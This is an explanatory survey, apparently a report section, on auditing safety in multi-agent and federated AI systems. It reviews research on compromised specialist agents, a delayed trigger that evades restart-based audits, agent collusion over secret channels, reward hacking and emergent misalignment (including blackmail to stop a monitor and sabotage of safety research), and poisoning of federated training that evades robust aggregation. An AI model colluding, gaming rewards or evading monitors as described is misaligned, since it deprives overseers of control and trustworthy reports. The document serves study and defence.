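The damage score covers the whole run, including whether the system used the right account and kept its data intact. A single compromised specialist produced the most amplification and the least damage, so an auditor who ranked risks by amplification would rank them wrongly. The amplification ratio is high partly because attacking only one agent keeps local harm small and leaves more unattacked agents whose outputs can change. Subtracting local from global harm leaves 0.65 for the unattacked agents in these runs, compared with 0.34 to 0.44 for the other kinds of interference.

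The ratio is a loose measure of harm because the score counts any difference from the clean run, including harmless rewording, and the formula does not subtract the difference that two clean runs would show. An attack counted as having "got through" if the interference took effect, nothing blocked the run and the system completed the task, even if no money reached the wrong account.

The scenarios with one compromised specialist are easier to compare because each alters only one agent. Attempts to lower a risk rating succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 44% for changing a share price and 42% for redirecting a transfer. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to later agents treating a risk rating as evidence about whether a request is legitimate. If they are right, a small decline in the agent that assesses risk could harm a bank more than a larger decline in the agent that drafts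 letters.

The delayed trigger fired only on every third request, so an auditor who restarts the whole system for each scenario would never set it off.

Checking individual tool calls did little against these attacks. ToolSafe, the call checker described earlier, still let through 47% to 68% of them. Rahman and colleagues' own defence, IntegrityGuard, compares each specialist's report with the tool results behind it before other agents can read it. IntegrityGuard reduced the share of attacks that got through to between 5% and 25%, but the system then handled only 60% to 88% of harmless requests correctly, compared with at least 97% without a defence. All seven agents used GPT-4o mini, an old model, and the study excludes compromise during training. It therefore shows how a fault spreads through a running team, but not whether a training round would introduce one.

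### Checks lost in a handover

A handover can cause harm even when every message is true. Suppose the records agent reports that a supplier is on file, and the payment agent takes this as confirmation of the account number in the invoice. Both agents have completed their tasks, but nobody has compared the invoice's account number with the one on file, because neither task included that check.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how harm can arise when agents split the work of a tool call. An agent that both prepares and runs the call can compare the arguments with what it has read. If a second agent runs the call, it may lack that context, including any record of which checks took place. Later agents can then treat a wrong customer number taken from a conversation as an established fact.

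Human approval can fail in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an approval screen that shows the first agent's purpose but not that later agents will call a payment service and change a financial database. The person who clicks "approve" has authorised actions they were not shown. An audit that checks only for a recorded approval would pass this case.

When several organisations supply parts of a system, perhaps no one can see the whole system. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee's passing complaint becomes a formal report, even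 though each component did roughly what its supplier built it to do. They want auditors to examine how components combine as well as how each behaves alone.

The evidence here is weaker than for amplification. Neumann and Singh's case is an illustration, and Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to draft their list of threats, which an expert then reviewed. Neither work measures how often agents lose a check in a handover. An auditor can still test for this by listing the checks the bank requires, naming the agent responsible for each, and staging a case that each check ought to stop. For example, a mismatched account number will get through if two agents each rely on the other to compare the numbers.

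### Collusion in words and in actions

Collusion occurs when some agents coordinate to pursue a goal that conflicts with the team's. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built tests for it in which agents share out software tasks, schedule meetings or manage patients and supplies in hospitals. The agents first exchange messages and then choose their actions. Because a formula gives the team's reward F for every joint choice, Nakamura and colleagues can compute what a coalition cost the team:

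regret = F(best joint choice) − F(actual joint choice)

They also compute each agent's regret, which is the reward it missed by not making its best choice, holding the others' choices fixed. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If outsiders missed 4 points on average and coalition members missed 1, the advantage is 3. Separately, a language model rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

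In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel. Their instructions were the same as in a control run without the channel and did not tell them to collude. Across 19 models, the channel raised the rating for collusive messages by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment detected no gain from the agents' actions. Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan in text to collude but often don't carry out the plan.

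In their abstract, Nakamura and colleagues go further and claim that most models show a propensity to collude when given a secret channel. For actions, the evidence is that 11 of 19 models had a higher coalition advantage than in the control, which is close to what chance would produce. GPT-4.1 mini showed a significant gain over 50 paired runs, but they chose it for the longer test because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory.

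The evidence from messages is ambiguous. In one example of private talk between uninstructed agents, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, as any good colleague might. The simplest of the three rating scales gives 2 points for coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an average rise of half a point may include a good deal of ordinary planning. The private channel gave the pair both secrecy and more room to communicate, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

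Instructions made a clearer difference. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the coalition's advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, and the message rating in those models rose by at least a full point. The colluding agents' roles also mattered. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. In a bank, the comparable agent is probably the one that can make payments.

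An auditor should therefore look at both messages and actions. Rating only the messages would have overstated what the uninstructed pairs did, while checking only the outcomes would miss a plan that failed only because a better-placed agent was absent. Regret is harder to measure in a bank than in these one-step tasks, because no formula gives the best reply to a complaint. Nakamura and colleagues allow the auditor to use the team's ordinary performance as the reference instead. They also assume the auditor already knows which agents form the coalition. An auditor would not have known this in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Nakamura and colleagues cite that incident as a case of agents pursuing a secondary goal.

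Whether a model forms a coalition can depend on which other models are in the team. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in competitive games a secret channel or secret advice, openly described as unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of offers, but the tool worked only if a chosen partner also agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret advice, yet only 3% of its offers led to an alliance, because it nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude refused.

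Claude's refusal was less dependable than it looks. When the wording was neutral and left out the unfairness, Claude accepted the secret channel every time and the advice in 49% of offers. It had also refused fair tools open to every player, so its original refusals don't show that it objected to unfairness. Accepting an advantage in a game is also quite different from defrauding an employer.

### Testing the versions that will run together

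A system audit has to test a particular combination of agent versions. Five agents with ten saved versions each allow 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and running 500 scenarios on each would take 50 million runs. But very few of these combinations will ever operate. If a bank updates one agent at a time, one version at a time, moving all five from version 1 to version 10 takes 45 replacements, which gives 46 combinations including the first. If all five agents share one adapter and differ only in their prompts, each training round updates them together, so ten versions give ten combinations.

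Partners outside the bank make the number of version combinations less predictable. If each of the five agents may be running its current or previous version, 2⁵ = 32 combinations are possible at any moment. The bank could test all 32, or refuse to connect to versions it has not tested.

An audit should follow the planned sequence of agent combinations and test again whenever one member changes. An agent's inputs include its partners' messages, so replacing one partner changes the conditions under which every other agent was tested. Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced one of four agents with a copy of the same model that had its refusals removed. On HarmBench, harmful answers rose from 18% to 43% in the sequential team and from 20% to 53% in the team with a synthesiser. The altered model alone gave harmful answers to 73% of requests, so the three unchanged agents reduced the harm but did not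 prevent it. This is an extreme case, because one ordinary training round would rarely change a model so drastically.

Spera's model gives auditors a first check that takes little effort. The auditor lists the smallest sets of capabilities that make a forbidden result possible, then looks for any planned team that holds a complete set. The auditor has to check whole teams rather than pairs, because a forbidden result may need capabilities from three agents. If a training round changes only weights, the list of capabilities stays the same, so the check gives the same result before and after the round even if the agents behave differently.

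Auditors have to run the whole team to detect changes in behaviour. They could use HARP's paired runs with little alteration. They would keep four agents fixed, run the same scenarios with the old and new versions of the fifth, and compare the tool calls of all five. Repeated runs of the old combination would show how much variation to expect from chance. Single agents are still worth testing first, because those tests need fewer resources and a failure directly identifies the faulty agent.

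Even a thorough test of one combination cannot prove it safe. Franco and Gershenson show that an auditor who can only observe an agent's choices must, in the worst case, examine every situation the agent can reach. If an agent remembers ten results and each can take ten values, that is 10¹⁰ + 9 situations. They built the agents in this proof to be as hard to check as possible. For practice, they suggest a weaker standard that limits the probability of a dangerous request on the inputs people expect to give the agent. An unsafe-action rate estimates this probability if the auditor's scenarios resemble real use.

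### What joint training has measured

Developers can also train a team's agents together, and Chen, Wang and colleagues measured safety before and after doing so. Their method keeps each agent's trajectories on its own machine, as federated learning does with clients' data, but divides the work by role. In each round:

1. Each machine trains its own copy of a shared adapter on its role's part of the team's trajectories, with a penalty for moving too far from a target.
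2. The machines average their copies, after adding a correction that each has carried over from earlier rounds.
3. Each machine adds the remaining difference between its copy and the average to its correction, which shifts its target for the next round.

The method is called ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers). In the sequential team with one altered agent, up to 24 rounds of ADMM lowered the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 43% to 25%, about the same as training in one place. Averaging without the correction in step 3 left the rate at 42%, no better than training each copy separately.

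This was deliberate safety training, with 380 harmful prompts and a reward for safe answers. It shows that joint training can repair a team's safety, but it also increased the same team's refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 10%. The safety figures compare only the start and end of training, while the round-by-round curves from Chen, Wang and colleagues plot training loss and disagreement between copies. A before-and-after comparison would miss a team that became less safe for several rounds and then recovered.

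They also trained a team on reasoning problems, which is closer to how the banks would train agents to work better. They report that the team's average accuracy over six tests rose from 73.9% to 75.6%, but not whether the team became more or less willing to answer harmful requests.

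## How ordinary training makes agents less safe

Developers usually train agents to complete more tasks, and many measure only whether the agents do so. When researchers also measured safety, they mostly found that the agents had become more likely to do harm, although nobody had trained them to. All of these researchers trained or updated their systems in one place, not in a federation.

### Drift, capability and sabotage

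A version that completes more harmful tasks than the last has not necessarily become more willing to do them. It may have become better at everything it attempts. The two effects multiply:

share of harmful tasks completed = share attempted × success rate among attempts

Suppose a bank's agent attempts 20% of harmful tasks and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, so it completes 6% of the tasks. If training raises the success rate to 60% without changing how often the agent attempts them, it completes 12%. The unsafe-action rate counts attempts, so it stays at 20%, and the change is a gain in capability rather than safety drift. The bank still faces twice the damage and may need stricter payment controls.

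Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, separates capability from willingness to break limits by keeping the tools, work and reward the same and changing only what the agent is allowed to do. The agent had to finish computing jobs with the help of an outside service. In one set of tests, its instructions allowed generous use of the service, and in the other they set a limit that the software did not enforce. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished work, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, did more real work in both settings, which shows a gain in capability. It also broke the limit for profit much more often. A profitable violation has to earn more than the best permitted strategy, so it takes skill as well as willingness. Shen therefore also counted all violations, profitable or not, and these increased too.

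Sabotage differs from drift in that someone deliberately supplies data or updates that make the model harmful, as a malicious participant in federated training might. The resulting agent may behave exactly like one that drifted, so an auditor who suspects sabotage needs evidence about the training as well as the behaviour.

### Fine-tuning on harmless tasks

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on demonstrations of ordinary web navigation or coding, then gave them harmless and harmful tasks. The harmful tasks ranged from spreading misinformation to deleting critical system files. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

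| Domain and model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| Web, GLM-4-9B | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Web, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| Code, GLM-4-9B | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-7B | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
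| Code, GPT-4o mini | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Code, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but greater skill may explain much of the increase on web tasks. Before fine-tuning, Qwen neither completed nor refused 83% of the harmful web tasks, probably because it could hardly operate a website. Afterwards that share fell to 30%, and Qwen refused slightly more often. The web percentages are all consistent with a test of 63 tasks, so the increase is only about six refusals. Hahm and colleagues describe a consistent loss of refusals, but their web results for GLM and Qwen do not show one. Llama's coding results are better evidence of drift, because it completed about 50% more harmful tasks and almost stopped refusing, while its success on harmless tasks did not change.

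Hahm and colleagues trace the lost refusals to the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of the reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token influences the next. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals in the web test began with "I cannot", and 86% of those in the coding test began with "I can't". The training demonstrations always began by doing the task, so the fine-tuned model gave high probability to openings that start the task and rarely produced the words that lead to a refusal.

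To test whether a response's first tokens determine whether the model refuses, researchers forced the fine-tuned Llama to begin with "I can't". It then refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22% to 10%. In coding, the same opening raised refusals only from 3% to 11%. The first tokens therefore explain the web results much better than the coding results. Searching automatically for a good opening sentence recovered many refusals with little loss of ability.

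Reinforcement learning can produce a similar loss. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights to answer harmless factual questions using a search tool. The reward depended on the answer's correctness and format. The trained models refused harmful requests about as strongly as the originals, often turning the request into a harmless search. For example, a model asked how to launder money might look up the legal consequences.

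The difference appeared under a diagnostic condition in which the model searches before it can refuse, so an auditor who relied on ordinary refusal tests would have passed these models. Under this condition, the trained models issued several harmful queries in a row, each seeking another part of what the user wanted. A judge model scored the safety of each query, and the scores were up to 68.6% lower for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama than for the original models. Yang, Padarha and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved over 200 training steps and found that the models answered questions more accurately as their queries under this condition became less safe. They attribute the decline in safety to the reward, since queries that closely match the user's request tend to find the right answer.

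The loss of safety was also avoidable. Yang, Padarha and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied harmful queries and added a training penalty for moving towards it. The penalty restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy.

### Rewards that make violations pay

The reward in the search study had nothing to do with harm, but a reward can also favour harm directly if breaking a limit is the best way to score. Shen built tasks in which the agent could meet the goal within its instructions but could score higher by violating them. The agent learned to exploit this even when only a quarter of the training tasks allowed it. After 128 updates, it violated its instructions for a higher score in 97.9% of attempts on one task. Because these tasks were designed to reward violations, the figure doesn't predict how often ordinary office work would have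 the same effect.

Shen's remedy was to subtract a penalty λ whenever the record of a task contained a violation:

training reward = task reward − λ × (1 if there was any violation, otherwise 0)

An agent does best by obeying its instructions only if the penalty λ is larger than the extra reward it can earn by violating them. If a bank's agent could score 0.9 by opening records it has no reason to open and 0.7 without opening them, a penalty of 0.1 would be too small, because the violation would still score 0.8. Shen used a penalty of 1. On 32 new tasks whose approval rules changed partway through, the agent trained with the penalty finished safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on the task reward alone. Both agents completed all the work. The method depends on software that can recognise each violation.

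In another of Shen's tasks, the agent had to repair software and report test results. Training pushed the reported score close to its maximum, while the agent repaired less. Exploiting the scoring to earn reward is called reward hacking, and learning to do it on one task may change how the agent behaves on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models in coding environments with exploitable scoring. The models learned to hack, and they also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals in other settings. Researchers call broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training emergent misalignment.

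In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with wrong tests that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. Their misalignment tests included a wide set of automated conversations and two agentic scenarios. In one scenario, the agent could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a system that monitors it. In the other, a trading assistant could frame a colleague to gain influence.

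Misalignment rose during training as the model began to hack. In some runs with the same set-up, the model never learned to hack and misalignment did not rise. It also did not rise when Jose and Stastny repaired the flaws in the environment. A whole run lasted only 24 steps, so testing a checkpoint from before the hacking began would have revealed little about one saved shortly afterwards. Because the researchers supplied the hints and broken tests, the study shows what happens once a model hacks but does not measure how often ordinary training leads to hacking.

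*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026), however, found that a model could learn to hack when just 1% of its supervised training examples contained hacks. The behaviour reappeared during later reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task. If one bank's successful logs include a few cases where the agent closed a complaint without resolving it, a later training round that rewards closed complaints might amplify and spread that behaviour too.

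Teaching a model good rules first may not stop later training from making it less safe. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and then trained it in coding environments that rewarded hacking. The original model's hacking rate on one test rose from 3% to 38%, and the models taught the rules also learned to hack. They hacked less than the original on simple written tasks, unlike the coding tasks used in training. But monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks, so a bank that trained its agent on good rules could find later misbehaviour harder to detect.

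### Repairs that reach chat but not tools

A developer who notices a decline in safety can add another round of safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues did this with prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The model then behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, so a developer who ran only chat tests after the last round could have concluded that the problem was fixed.

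Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern using text alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes these models misbehave well beyond coding tasks, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards the models could look safe on standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers again when a prompt resembled the coding data.

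Mixing good and bad examples in one round did not solve the problem either. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked it to fill in a coding template. Dubiński and colleagues used deliberately bad data, and a bank's logs should contain far fewer harmful examples. Still, if a bank trained its agent on invoices in a certain format, an auditor should use that format in some of the test scenarios, because any bad habits learned from those invoices may appear only with that format.

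### Decline without new weights

The studies discussed so far changed a model's weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents get worse as they try to improve themselves by updating their model, memory, tools or workflow. They call such a decline misevolution.

One study tested models that generate their own training tasks, and safety fell in every model it compared. It also followed two Qwen models through 200 steps of self-training, testing each for harmful text every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. Some of these models came straight from pre-training, so they had little safety training to lose. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions and avoided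 phishing sites no longer did either after training itself.

Memory had a large effect on safety even though the weights stayed fixed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised useful strategies from its past tasks over three rounds. With these summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and completed 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor completed the remaining 25%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

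Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. It remained stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure the size of the collapse precisely, but the cause is clear from the logs. The same thing could happen to a bank's agent between two audits, without any training.

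Agents can create a different problem when they write their own tools. Shao and colleagues gave agents built on eight models a simple task for which they might write a tool, followed by a similar task where safety mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent used it carelessly. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could identify patients. The tests had no earlier version of the agents for comparison, so they show new risks from tool-making but don't measure a decline in safety.

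The workflow experiment did compare safety before and after optimization. An automatic method made 20 attempts to improve a coding system's performance by rearranging it, without changing the underlying model. The best-performing design generated three solutions and used another component to choose or combine the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and completed harmful tasks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The choosing component tended to select detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

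### When safety training persists

Training agents to be more helpful does not always make them less safe. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected a large loss of safety but didn't find one. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, where most requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose. A safe agent checks the records or asks for the dose instead of guessing.

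Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, first for safety and then for helpfulness. He used direct preference optimisation, which shows the model a better and a worse trajectory for the same task and makes the better one more likely. To measure how much safety survived, he compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

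Plaut found that an average of 84% of the safety gain persisted through later helpfulness training, with a range from 64% to 105% across models and settings. For example, if the safety scores were 2.5 after safety training only, 1.5 after helpfulness training only and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, persistence would be (2.34 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5) = 84%. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

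Plaut presents this as a new line of evidence rather than a contradiction of earlier studies, and the designs differ in several ways. Hahm and colleagues measured whether agents carry out harmful requests, while Plaut mainly measured whether they carry out legitimate requests recklessly. His models were unsafe despite their developers' safety training, so he first made them safe, using the same kind of task that he later used for helpfulness training and testing. Safety learned through tool use may hold up better in tool use than safety learned in chat.

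The second round of training also taught different things in the two studies. Hahm and colleagues' demonstrations always showed an agent doing the task. Plaut's better trajectories were more helpful, but helpfulness in his data was almost unrelated to safety (R² = 0.01), so learning from them did little to push the model toward recklessness. Plaut suggests that a safe model may already be close to a good solution for helpfulness. He also acknowledges that his helpfulness training may have been weak, which would make any earlier training look durable.

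No experiment has compared these explanations directly. If the content of the second round matters most, the banks should expect results closer to those of Hahm and colleagues, because logs of completed payments mainly show an agent carrying out tasks. Plaut tested only one further round. If each new round removed 16% of the remaining safety gain, about half of the original gain would be gone after four rounds, but nobody knows whether losses continue at that rate.

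Safety training can last, but whether it does depends on the training that follows. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later capability training, and others in which the benefits of early alignment training disappeared.

### Changes from one stage to the next

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after one kind of training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) instead tested twelve published checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Two of its branches, Instruct and Think, start from the same pre-trained model. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first. Both went through supervised training on examples, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. For harmful requests,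 the table gives the percentage of final answers that a judge model labelled unsafe.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct after supervised training | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final version | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think after supervised training | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final version | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Post-training as a whole made both branches much safer, but not steadily. Preference optimisation increased the unsafe rate in both, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of the Instruct branch's increase on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, the final Instruct version gave unsafe answers about twice as often as the checkpoint two stages earlier. Comparing only the pre-trained and final models would show a large improvement but miss the later decline in safety.

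The higher rates for Think may not be due to reasoning, because the two branches also used different data and training goals. Latif and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by switching it on and off in Qwen3 models without changing their weights. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the smallest increase could be due to chance. Auditors therefore need to keep this setting fixed when comparing versions. All these results concern text, and nobody tested the OLMo checkpoints with tools.

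### Clean data and learned tendencies

A bank might try to keep its training data from making an agent less safe by removing every harmful action from its logs. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this approach on trajectories that another model had written. In some, an agent took actions such as shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission. Dixit had a model delete those steps, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each version of the data, and measured how often each fine-tuned model leaked confidential information in a simulated scenario.

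| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Trajectories with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories without the harmful actions | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Filtering out the harmful steps made almost no difference. Data that were harmless from the start did less damage but still more than doubled the rate of leaks. Dixit calls the effect phantom transfer and concludes that the tendency is spread across the whole trajectory, so deleting the harmful steps doesn't remove it. The experiment doesn't show what carries the tendency, which could be the choice of words in the tool calls or the order in which the agent uses its tools. The gaps left by the deleted steps might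 also have an effect.

The effect was narrow. The models rarely resorted to blackmail and never schemed in the tests for it. The leak rate was measured in one scenario, on one model and with supervised training only, and it might change if the scenario were worded differently. However, the filtered data show that training on harmless-looking logs can produce a harmful agent. An auditor who read every log from one of the banks and found no forbidden action would still have to test an agent trained on them to know whether it would leak customer data.

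The choice of behavioural test matters as well. Dixit also ran four broad safety benchmarks, covering dangerous knowledge, toxic language, gender bias and truthfulness. Scores fell by similar amounts for nearly all the fine-tuned models, including the one trained on ToolACE, even though that model leaked far less than the others in the scenario where the agent could leak something.

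## Harmful updates from participants in federated training

A bank that trains its agent alone on bad logs puts its own customers at risk. In federated training, the server averages that bank's update with the other banks' updates and sends the result to every bank. The other banks cannot inspect the logs behind the change.

If the current model is w and client i returns w + Δᵢ, federated averaging produces

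new model = w + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₖΔₖ

where pᵢ is client i's share of the training data. Suppose the smallest of the three banks, with a share of 0.1, raises one weight by 0.5 while the other two leave it alone. The weight then rises by 0.05 at all three banks. If the small bank repeats this for ten rounds and nobody else's data push the weight back, the rise reaches 0.5 everywhere. Averaging weakens a single harmful update, but a client that keeps sending the same kind can still have its full effect.

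An update is harmful if the averaged model is less safe with it than without it:

harm of update i = unsafe-action rate with update i − unsafe-action rate without it

An update can be harmful under this definition whatever its sender intended. A malicious bank might want its rivals' agents to leak data, while a careless one might train on logs in which staff made payments before asking for approval. The effect on the other banks could be the same, although they would expel the first bank and help the second clean its logs. Measuring harm this way would require building and testing an extra model for every client in every round, so researchers have looked for signs of harm that are easier to check in the updates themselves.

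### The first demonstration

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) say they were the first to show, in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, that clients can undermine the safety of a jointly trained language model. In their threat model, each attacker is one client that tries to make the shared model answer harmful requests but behave normally otherwise. It can train on any data, but it otherwise follows the same procedure as other clients. It doesn't need control over the server or access to other clients' data.

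The federation had ten clients, three of them malicious, and the server randomly selected three clients in each of 100 rounds. Each client held 500 examples and trained a LoRA adapter for the base version of Llama-2-7B. Harmless clients trained on real conversations from one of two public collections, LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

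Ye and colleagues then gave the final model a standard set of harmful requests. They scored its replies with Rule, a program that matches text against fixed phrases, and MD-Judge, a language model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of replies scored as safe. The third row shows the best result in each column from six standard defences, and the last row shows the results of a repair made after training.

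| Condition | LMSYS-Chat, Rule | LMSYS-Chat, MD-Judge | WildChat, Rule | WildChat, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 82.88 | 66.15 | 79.04 | 43.27 |
| Three malicious clients, plain averaging | 49.81 | 25.96 | 38.65 | 12.31 |
| Best of six standard defences | 55.96 | 27.88 | 41.35 | 14.04 |
| Plain averaging, then repair | 77.31 | 84.23 | 82.12 | 82.12 |

According to the abstract, the attack reduced the safety rate by 70%, the standard defences recovered at most 4 points, and the repair recovered up to 69. The 70% is consistent with a relative fall, such as the one from 43.27 to 12.31 on MD-Judge. The largest fall in points on that measure was about 55. With a different set of malicious data, a defence called DnC exceeded the 4-point limit, raising one Rule score by 15 points, but only to 45.58, far below the 79.04 without an attack.

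The attack also worked in larger federations. When 30% of clients were malicious, the Rule score fell by about 37 points with 50 clients and about 42 points with 100. In the 2024 first version of their paper, Ye and colleagues tested only Llama 2. They later added Mistral-7B, whose Rule score fell from 89.81 to 45.77.

One baseline had no malicious clients, but programming examples replaced half of each client's conversations. Its Rule score was 60.00, compared with 82.88 for conversations alone. Ordinary data therefore lowered the score by about 23 points, compared with 33 for three attackers. This is probably because the model learned to refuse mainly from the conversations and now had half as many to learn from. Leaving out one client at a time would not have exposed the problem, because every client held the same mixture.

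### Why comparing updates failed

The six standard defences are robust aggregation methods, which are meant to limit the influence of unusual updates. For example, if three banks return 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 for the same weight, the server can take the median, 0.20, which would stay the same if the third bank returned 50. A trimmed mean discards the extreme values before averaging. Krum keeps the updates closest to the rest, and DnC removes those that lie furthest along the main direction in which the updates differ. FoolsGold and Residual recalculate how much each client's update counts. To compare updates, the server has to see them individually, which some privacy methods prevent.

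Such comparisons work best when a malicious client's update conflicts with the others, as when one client labels cats as dogs while everyone else labels them correctly. Ye and colleagues argue that harmful answers create no such conflict. Training on a full answer rewards the model for following the instruction in detail, whether the question is harmless or harmful, so the two kinds of training can change the weights in similar ways.

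To check this, they ran a federation with six harmless and four malicious clients, using five datasets, and measured how closely the directions of the clients' updates matched in the last round. The malicious clients did not form a visible group. Krum gave two harmless clients no weight, and all four defences they examined gave some weight to malicious clients.

Random sampling can make comparison harder still. With ten clients, three malicious, there are 120 ways to draw three:

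| Malicious clients among the three drawn | Number of draws | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 29% |
| 1 | 63 | 53% |
| 2 | 21 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 1% |

Only 29% of rounds contain no malicious client, and malicious clients are the majority in 22 of the 120 draws (18%). In those rounds, a method that favours typical updates may treat the harmless client as the unusual one. The chance of at least one round with a malicious majority in any ten rounds is about 87%.

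A malicious client can do damage without being in the majority. When one client in ten was malicious, it took part in about 30% of rounds and was always outnumbered two to one. The Rule score with WildChat still fell from 79.04 to 54.81, so the roughly 70% of rounds without that client did not undo the damage. In this test, the Krum and DnC defenses lowered the score further, to just under 48.

Sampling also affects what an auditor finds, because two model versions from the same federation may differ partly due to who took part in the latest rounds. If three banks all trained in every round, they would avoid this variation, but a careless bank among them would contribute every time.

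### Repairing the averaged model

The repair in the first table does not require identifying who sent the harmful updates. After the last round, the server trains the averaged adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some pairing harmful requests with safe replies and others pairing ordinary requests with helpful ones.

The MD-Judge score with WildChat rose from 12.31 to 82.12 when another language model wrote these examples, to 57.69 when the damaged model wrote its own, and to only 17.50 when they came from an existing dataset. In the most successful of these repairs, helpfulness fell from 4.54 to 4.33 on the ten-point scale that Ye and colleagues used.

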